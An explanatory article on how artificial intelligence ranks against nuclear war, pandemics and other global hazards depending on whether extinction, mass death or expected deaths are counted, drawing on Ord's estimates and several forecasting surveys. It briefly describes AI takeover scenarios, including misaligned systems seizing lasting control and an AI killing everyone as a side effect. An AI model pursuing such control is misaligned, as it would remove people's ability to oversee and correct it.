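# How AI's rank among global hazards depends on whether extinction, mass death or expected deaths are counted

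## What is being ranked, and by what measure?

Global catastrophic risks are threats that could do serious damage worldwide. Familiar examples include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts, and researchers have listed artificial intelligence (AI) beside them since at least 2008. The reason for comparing such different hazards, according to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute's summary of a 2008 essay collection, is that attention is scarce and prevention is costly, so anyone allocating either has to weigh one hazard against another.

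AI's rank among global hazards depends on which outcome is counted. Someone may consistently believe that AI is likelier than any other hazard to kill every human being, and that a war or a pandemic is far likelier than AI to kill several hundred million people. That person would put AI first in a list ranked by chance of extinction, but below war and disease in a list ranked by chance of a disaster with hundreds of millions of deaths. Both lists can be right given the same evidence about AI.

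### Ord's list

The best-known list that ranks AI first comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the chance at about 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals do not match humanity's), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for naturally arising pandemics. Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

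Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Engineered pandemics could therefore overtake AI, since only about a factor of three separates them. Nuclear war would still rank well below AI. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear one three times too low, the hundredfold gap between them would only shrink to about elevenfold. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a researcher writing as MichaelA found the margin surprisingly narrow for this subject and suspected that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude might still be appropriate. The uncertainty is smaller for asteroid impacts, where there is relevant evidence and fairly well-established models.

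In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he kept the nuclear figure low partly because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war, fought with the arsenals of the time, to human extinction. There was also no solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good. A reader can accept both points and still expect a nuclear war to kill a very large share of the people now alive. Those deaths would add very little to the nuclear figure in Ord's list if the survivors rebuilt.

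In the same talk, Ord reviewed what had changed since the book. Climate risk had fallen because emissions no longer followed the worst of the standard scenarios. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last US–Russian arms treaty was about to expire, and a donor that had supplied some 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, Ord saw large changes in both directions. With AI, a race between the biggest technology companies raised the risk, while sudden interest from governments lowered it. Ord gave no new numbers, but said that the old ones were round figures and that none had "moved that far".

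Ord's book called the case for AI risk the most speculative of the major ones. In a November 2025 podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described it as "certainly less speculative now" and pointed to the public statement in which many leaders of the top AI labs had put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. Ord added that some bright people in the field still think the danger overblown. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave 2038 as a median date for AI capable of taking over the world, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred years away. The 2020 list is therefore best read as a dated personal estimate rather than a current forecast.

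### What counts as an AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers several different events. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over the world. People could also use AI to take over. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* Ord describes a head of state with an army of loyal drones, and the boss of an AI company who asks a superintelligent system how to seize power. Malicious use includes a would-be terrorist with undergraduate biology who builds a virus, using an AI for the help that a professor could give. Ord's remaining scenario involves no attack. AI systems that earn their own income outcompete people at work and gain an ever larger share of the money, which gives them power. AI catastrophe also includes accidents in critical systems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, professional-grade forecasters and the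 public, asked its members in mid-2026 about harm from AI on a much smaller scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they named infrastructure errors introduced by AI, cyberattacks, military systems, transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation.

An estimate of "the risk from AI" may cover several kinds of scenario or only one. MichaelA could not tell which ones Ord's 1 in 10 included. Ord's book concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. The boundary between AI and other hazards is also unclear. Ord lists engineered pandemics and unaligned AI separately, and a virus that a terrorist designs with a chatbot's help could be counted under either. Counting such cases under AI raises AI's rank and lowers that of pandemics,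 even though the chance of anyone dying is unchanged. Forecasters try to settle this through the wording of their questions. LEAP's wording is "directly caused by AI". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by leading language models, which requires AI to be the "proximate cause". Under either wording, two careful people could still classify the terrorist's virus differently.

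### The terms

Extinction means the death of all humans, though forecasters allow a few survivors. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. An existential catastrophe is any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or in another way.

The most discussed of the other ways is disempowerment, in which humans lose control over their future, whether or not many die. Some writers use the word more loosely. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* applies it whenever humans or the values they endorse lose causal influence over decisions and events, even if only one person loses agency. Only a permanent loss for humanity as a whole would be an existential catastrophe.

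A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale, and a sub-extinction catastrophe is one that leaves enough survivors for humanity to continue. An AI takeover that killed nobody would still be an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered.

Public discussion uses these terms inconsistently. A May 2026 lecture on the website of the Australian Treasury (2026) defines extinction as the loss of the entire species, then cites Ord for odds of 1 in 6 over the coming century. Ord's figure is the total for existential catastrophe, which includes collapses and dystopias in which billions of people are still alive. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) narrows "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, to extinction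 caused by AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the phrase in that title from an AI researcher and reasonably asks which outcomes would be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is the most likely candidate, but the phrase doesn't specify.

"P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, has the same defect. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports two estimates that look alike. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable". Only Hubinger's estimate has a defined event and a deadline, at least as Harford reports them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by tying each one to an objective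 measure and a date. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the result, which is one reason forecasters also ask about smaller disasters.

Expected deaths are the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the number it kills. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and kills *d*ᵢ people, the total is

*E* = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Counting expected deaths applies the ordinary notion of risk as probability times magnitude, which Baum restates in a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By this measure, even a small chance of extinction amounts to a large number of deaths. Gowers estimates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Ord, in the interview with Wiblin, equates a 1% chance of extinction with roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World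 War caused. Both figures count only people alive at the time, and the calculation doesn't settle whether extinction should weigh more because it also rules out every later generation.

### How large is a global catastrophe?

The threshold for "global catastrophe" varies enormously between definitions, while the one for extinction is nearly fixed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 collection, wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would qualify as a global catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. They saw no need yet for an exact line in between. Baum and others have used the upper pair of figures as the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a far higher threshold for LEAP, requiring that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period be dead by its end. With a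 world population of 8 billion, that means over 800 million deaths, eighty times Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure.

Covid-19 falls between the two thresholds. Ord puts its possible death toll at more than 25 million, which makes it a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard. It would have had to kill about thirty times as many people to meet LEAP's threshold.

Work on AI often uses lower thresholds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called harm catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. By that standard, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A separate LEAP question sets the threshold for a "major harm event" at 50 deaths or $100 billion.

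The money thresholds also cause problems, because each definition sets a different amount of damage against one death. The ratio is $1 million per death for Bostrom and Ćirković, $100,000 for MIT, $2 billion for LEAP's harm event and $2.2 million for one of the AIRO severity levels (100,000 deaths or $220 billion). The Forecasting Research Institute presents the AIRO amounts as equivalents and cautions that the resulting forecasts are not forecasts of deaths alone. The other definitions may simply treat deaths and damage as alternative triggers. Either way, a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic by MIT's definition but far below Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe. A high probability of "catastrophe" from AI may therefore describe events that nobody would compare to a nuclear war.

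### Two invented hazards

An invented example shows how much these choices can affect a ranking. In a world of 8 billion people, Hazard A has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. Hazard B has a 20% chance of killing 500 million people and a separate 0.01% chance of killing everyone.

For A, the expected deaths are 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million. For B, the smaller disaster contributes 20% of 500 million, or 100 million, and extinction adds 0.01% of 8 billion, or 0.8 million, for a total of about 101 million.

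| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 0.01% | A, by 100 to 1 |
| Chance of more than 800 million deaths | 1% | 0.01% | A, by 100 to 1 |
| Chance of at least 500 million deaths | 1% | 20.01% | B, by 20 to 1 |
| Chance of at least 10 million deaths | 1% | 20.01% | B, by 20 to 1 |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 101 million | B, by about 1.3 to 1 |

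Every row uses the same beliefs. The hazards differ in their extinction share, which is the probability that a hazard causes extinction divided by the probability that it causes a global catastrophe of any size. If a global catastrophe is defined as at least 10 million deaths, the share is 100% for A and about 1 in 2,000 for B.

The second row counts global catastrophes, which LEAP defines using a threshold of 10% of humanity killed. B's main danger is a disaster that kills 500 million people, which is below that threshold, so it isn't counted and A leads by as much as it does on extinction. If B's usual toll were 850 million, B would lead that row by 20 to 1. A ranking by "global catastrophe" can therefore depend on whether a typical war or pandemic kills slightly more or slightly fewer people than the threshold.

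The ranking by expected deaths is also more sensitive to errors in the probabilities than the other two. A would overtake B on expected deaths if A's chance of extinction were 1.3% instead of 1%, or if B's probability were 15% instead of 20%. If every probability could be off by the factor of three that Ord allowed, A would still lead on extinction and B would still lead at 500 million deaths, but either could lead on expected deaths.

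Finally, suppose A is a takeover, still with a probability of 1%, in which AI systems gain permanent control and kill no one. A's expected deaths fall from 80 million to zero, and it drops below B in every row of the table. A's rank stays the same on a list like Ord's, which counts the loss of humanity's future however it happens.

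## Where does AI rank in published forecasts at different death tolls?

Two surveys, one from 2008 and one from 2022, allow a direct comparison because each had the same people judge the same hazards at more than one death toll. In 2008, AI ranked much lower for smaller disasters than for extinction. In 2022, it ranked one place lower among people with a strong forecasting record, and its rank did not change among experts.

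### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median (the middle answer) for each question.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
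| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

AI ranked seventh of the eight hazards for disasters with at least a million deaths. It tied for fifth with natural pandemics at a billion deaths, and for first at extinction with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things molecule by molecule. Natural pandemics ranked lower as the death toll rose. By these medians, a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people but only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone.

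The AI figure is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. Taken literally, this means that any AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war on that scale would do so only one time in ten. Some respondents may well have thought of superintelligent AI this way. But people also tend to choose round numbers when guessing at remote events, and 5% may have seemed a suitable small figure for both questions. Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant zero. If sceptics tended to skip the AI questions, the AI medians are too high.

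The rows overlap as well. A nuclear war counts under both "nuclear wars" and "all wars", and a war fought with nanotechnology weapons would presumably count twice too. Without the row for all wars, AI is sixth of seven at a million deaths, joint fourth at a billion and still joint first for extinction. The AI and war rows also add up every death before 2100, while the pandemic rows count only the worst outbreak, which lowers the pandemic estimates.

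Climate change was not on the list. Several respondents wrote in climate-induced disasters as a significant risk, but they gave no figures with which to rank it. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They named the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind, as one likely bias. The respondents had gathered for four days to discuss global catastrophes, so examples would have come easily to them.

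### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to draw out more careful answers. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions) and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of discussion. Finally, participants saw other groups' forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own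 forecasts once more. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers could promise prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but 2100 was too far away for that. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and the closest predictions scored highest. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, people who do well at this also tend to be accurate about the near future. It is unknown whether they are more accurate about the distant future.

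The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. A global catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and the last column gives the share of each hazard's catastrophe risk that is extinction risk.

| Hazard | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 2% |
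| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | about 9% |

Superforecasters' estimates put AI first for extinction and second for disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity. They thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cross the 10% threshold. AI ranked above pandemics on both measures, by a very large margin for extinction but a small one at the 10% threshold, where natural and engineered pathogens together had a probability of 1.8%. AI may not rank above pandemics at lower death tolls.

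The figures for the 10% threshold include extinction. Subtracting the probability of extinction leaves about 3.9% for nuclear weapons and 1.75% for AI, so nuclear weapons still rank above AI for catastrophes short of extinction.

AI's lead on extinction also depends on the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%) and fifty times as likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity. By 2050, they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.03% against 0.01%) but much less likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity (0.73% against 1.83%). They stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Even then, Hadshar reports, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when they had to assume very advanced AI by 2070.

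### Why the order changes

The order changes because extinction makes up about 18% of the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe and only about 2% of their probability of a nuclear one. Their written arguments may explain why the nuclear share is so low. Many forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take either many warheads aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate. Killing everyone would be far harder, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and some people live in places nobody would target, such as Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra.

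Forecasters raised the same difficulty about AI. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number around ten thousand, twice the XPT's threshold for extinction. An AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that it might kill everyone as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would affect even the remotest island. The example is far-fetched, but it shows how an AI catastrophe could continue past the point where forecasters thought the deaths from a nuclear war would stop.

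The shares are rough, because each is a ratio of two medians, which can differ greatly from the typical forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, which gives an extinction share of 5%, but the three people's own shares are 90%, 1% and 1%.

The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, but their medians for the hazards in the table add up to only 0.47%. Hazards missing from the table may explain part of the gap.

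The order of nuclear weapons and AI at the 10% threshold is uncertain, because the twofold gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. One team noted that the choice of base rate for nuclear war, or how often such an event has happened in the past, could alone change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters started from zero, since no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, and others started from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

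AI's lead on extinction looks more solid, but it shrinks among the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores. The top fifth of superforecasters gave AI a 1.82% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, close to the figure for all superforecasters. But their extinction figure was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the 0.38% in the table and barely above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave nuclear weapons. High scorers tended to give lower figures for every hazard, so their own nuclear figure was probably lower too. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters owed their high scores to predicting one another's forecasts. They are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

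The pathogen figures come from surveys taken before and after the main tournament, in which participants gave no reasons for their answers. The institute kept these questions out of the tournament itself because it feared that written arguments about them would give someone dangerous ideas. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, so it must have started at roughly 0.1%, in the same range as their figure for nuclear weapons. The ranking of engineered pathogens against nuclear weapons as extinction risks is much less settled than AI's lead over both.

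### What the experts said

AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Comparing those figures with the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons would show little about how the hazards rank, because the experts gave higher probabilities for nearly every hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any hazard at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Using estimates from the specialists in each hazard makes the comparison fairer.

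| Hazard | Specialists | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | about 30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | about 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 | 3% | 1% | about 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 7 | 0.85% | 0.01% | about 1% |

On these figures AI ranks first on both measures, so the order no longer reverses. AI stays first even when extinction is excluded, at 9% against about 7.5% for nuclear weapons. In the specialists' figures, nuclear weapons rank ahead of AI at the 10% threshold only for the years up to 2030, at 1% against 0.35%. The two tie on extinction for that period, at 0.02%.

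Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens swap ranks because engineered pathogens have the highest extinction share of the four. This seems to conflict with Williams, who writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group of experts rated biological risk the least likely of the three man-made hazards to cause extinction. The biology experts' median of 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, so one or two different answers could have changed their median substantially.

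AI's first place at the 10% threshold depends heavily on whose AI forecast is used. The nuclear forecasts were similar across groups: 8% from nuclear experts, 8% from experts in other fields and 7.24% from general researchers on existential risk. The AI specialists' forecast of 12% for AI is higher than all three, but the superforecasters' 2.13% is far lower. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave 3% and 0.24%, below the nuclear experts' figures on both measures. Five people are too few to settle the ranking, and the best-scoring nuclear experts may also have given lower figures than their colleagues.

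The experts were also an unusual sample. One commenter on the institute's announcement quoted the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long taken existential risk seriously. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Replying to Williams's article, the institute's team said that its biology experts were probably more worried about catastrophe than people at a large health-security conference would be. If the AI experts were unrepresentative in the same way, the 12% figure overstates what their field believed in 2022.

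Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between superforecasters and experts, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on near-term questions, so this result gives no reason to prefer either group's ranking.

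The wording of the questions may matter too. In a separate test, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. The ranking would stay the same if the wording lowered the estimates for every hazard equally, but nobody has shown that it does.

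### Metaculus

A third comparison comes from the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' forecasts. Users estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. They also estimate how likely each hazard is to be the cause if this happens, and how likely each kind of catastrophe is to kill at least 95% of humanity. In June 2022, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) multiplied these estimates to get a probability for each hazard at both tolls.

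| Hazard | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 0.06% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 0.11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | no figure |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.06% |

AI ranked first on both measures, as it did among the XPT's experts. It led by a modest margin for a global catastrophe, but for near-extinction it accounted for five times as much risk as all the other hazards combined. Near-extinction here is a weaker condition than extinction in the XPT, because killing 95% of 8 billion people would leave 400 million alive, enough for humanity to continue.

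The AI figures have since changed a lot. In about October 2024, Metaculus users put the chance of a 10% fall in population at 30%, and the chance that AI would be the cause if that happened at 37%. Together these imply about an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe, more than three times the 2022 figure. Metaculus estimates of the chance that such a catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity have also varied widely. The estimate was 65% in September 2024 and 45% late that year, when 241 people had forecast and the site showed a range from 13% to 86%. By August 2025 it was 22%. Multiplying the 11% by these three estimates would give a chance of near-extinction from AI of about 2% to 7%.

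AI still ranks first for near-extinction. Even the lowest of those shares, 22%, is well above the 8% that users gave for a biological catastrophe in autumn 2024 and the 1% for a climate disaster in August 2025. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The paper also repeats a warning that such forecasts probably lean towards optimism, because points are worthless if everyone is dead and users therefore lose nothing by predicting survival.

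### What the 10% threshold leaves out

Most of the wars and pandemics that people worry about would kill less than a tenth of humanity. Covid-19 killed well under 1%.

XPT participants answered questions about a 1% death toll, but only for pathogens. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3.63% chance that a natural one would. The biology experts' figures were 10.25% and 8.14%. The superforecasters' probability for an engineered pathogen was five times as high at the 1% threshold as at the 10% threshold, and their probability for a natural one was nearly four times as high.

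There is no matching figure for AI at 80 million deaths. The superforecasters' 2.13% would have to more than triple at that threshold for AI to stay ahead of the two kinds of pandemic combined. In 2008, the AI median only doubled when the toll dropped from a billion deaths to a million, so a threefold rise looks doubtful if that pattern still holds. AI therefore probably falls behind disease as well as nuclear war somewhere between 800 million and 80 million deaths, at least for superforecasters.

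Natural pandemics might rank even higher if past outbreaks were given more weight. XPT teams most often estimated that outbreaks killing more than 1% of humanity had historically occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several noted that this rate would imply a 20–24% chance of another by 2100, about six times the superforecasters' median. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because they expected vaccines and other modern medicine to limit deaths.

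A threshold of a tenth of humanity also excludes smaller nuclear attacks. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, but a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by then. Some ruled out nuclear terrorism at the higher threshold because they doubted that terrorists could acquire hundreds of warheads. In the 2008 survey, nuclear terrorism had ranked above AI at a million deaths. The XPT results have no row for non-nuclear war, which would have counted towards the top row of the 2008 survey.

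The five-year window excludes slow harms, however large they become. A hazard that killed 10 million people a year for 70 years would kill 700 million, but only 50 million in any five-year period, well under 1% of humanity. Warming could do much of its harm this way, through heat, hunger and disease over decades. The XPT's catastrophe questions did not cover climate change as a cause, but Metaculus users did consider it. Their 0.51% means only that few of them expected climate change or geoengineering to kill hundreds of millions of people within five years. They could expect warming to kill just as many over a century and still give the same answer.

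## Does the order hold if AI advances quickly?

In 2022, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, a ranking that depended partly on their guesses about how fast AI would improve. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how likely an AI catastrophe would be, separately for slow and rapid progress. Based on the experts' answers, AI ranks first at that death toll if progress is rapid, and probably second to nuclear weapons if it is slow.

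### LEAP's ninth wave

The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel began in 2025 with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises near-identical scenarios from a survey of economists and others. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days, and robots do the dishes as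 fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, does years of research in months or days, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as a person, but it need not be widely used.

The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The figures for the slow and rapid scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave, and the middle row comes from the institute's article introducing its AIRO dashboard.

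| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophe risk to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | about 50% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

For the slow and rapid rows, the institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk and took the median, which avoids the problem of dividing one group median by another. The 50% is cruder because it is the 5% for AI divided by the 10% that experts gave for a catastrophe from any cause.

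Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, and they attribute 67% of that risk to AI, so no other hazard could rank above it. If progress is slow, AI accounts for only 30% of the risk, and its rank depends on how the other 70% is divided. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear weapons made up about two-thirds of the non-AI risk in both the superforecasters' and the specialists' forecasts. If that proportion still holds, nuclear weapons account for about 47% of the risk with slow progress, which puts them above AI, and about 22% with rapid progress. The two would tie if AI's share were 40%. Experts who assumed no particular scenario put AI's share above that.

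These figures include extinction, but AI would probably still rank first without it if AI advances quickly. On the same assumption, nuclear weapons would have a probability of about 3.3%, so AI would stay ahead unless extinction made up more than two-thirds of its 10%. The 25% extinction share from the AI experts of 2022 would leave AI at 7.5% for catastrophes with survivors. The highest Metaculus estimate, a 65% share for near-extinction, would leave it at 3.5%, just above nuclear weapons.

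AI's rank is harder to judge at lower death tolls. LEAP had no question about disasters that kill at least 1% of humanity, for which the biology experts of 2022 gave engineered pathogens a 10.25% chance. In the rapid world, AI's chance of killing that many people must be at least the 10% given for the higher threshold, because any disaster that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. On those numbers, AI would rank roughly level with engineered pathogens or above them.

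In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Experts seem to have expected hazards other than AI to be about as dangerous at either speed. In the slow world, AI's 2% chance makes up 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 6.7%, with 4.7 points from other hazards. In the rapid world, other hazards account for 5 points.

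The experts did expect rapid progress to save lives from ordinary disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the following wave, in which the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Those deaths are too few in any five-year period to affect the catastrophe figures.

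The institute's summary of the ninth wave quotes only experts on the two scenarios, so it is unclear whether superforecasters would also move AI into first place. Forecasts by language models give some outside support to the experts' order. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of the four models on AIRO was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause, so AI's share was about 65%. Its share was 43% for the years to 2030 and 25% for the next twelve months. The models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute argues for taking these forecasts seriously because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that result is weak evidence of accuracy about events decades away.

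### A much smaller AI disaster

LEAP's members also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. They named infrastructure errors and cyberattacks most often as causes, ahead of military systems.

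Superforecasters were more worried than experts that AI would kill 50 people, so people can doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity without thinking it is safe in general. But the experts' 62% chance of 50 deaths over a quarter of a century would put AI near the bottom of a list of hazards, because wars, epidemics and earthquakes each kill 50 people somewhere in almost every year. When the threshold rises from 50 deaths to 800 million, the experts' probability for AI falls about thirtyfold, to 2%, while the probability for a war or an epidemic falls from near certainty.

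### Which scenario fits late 2026?

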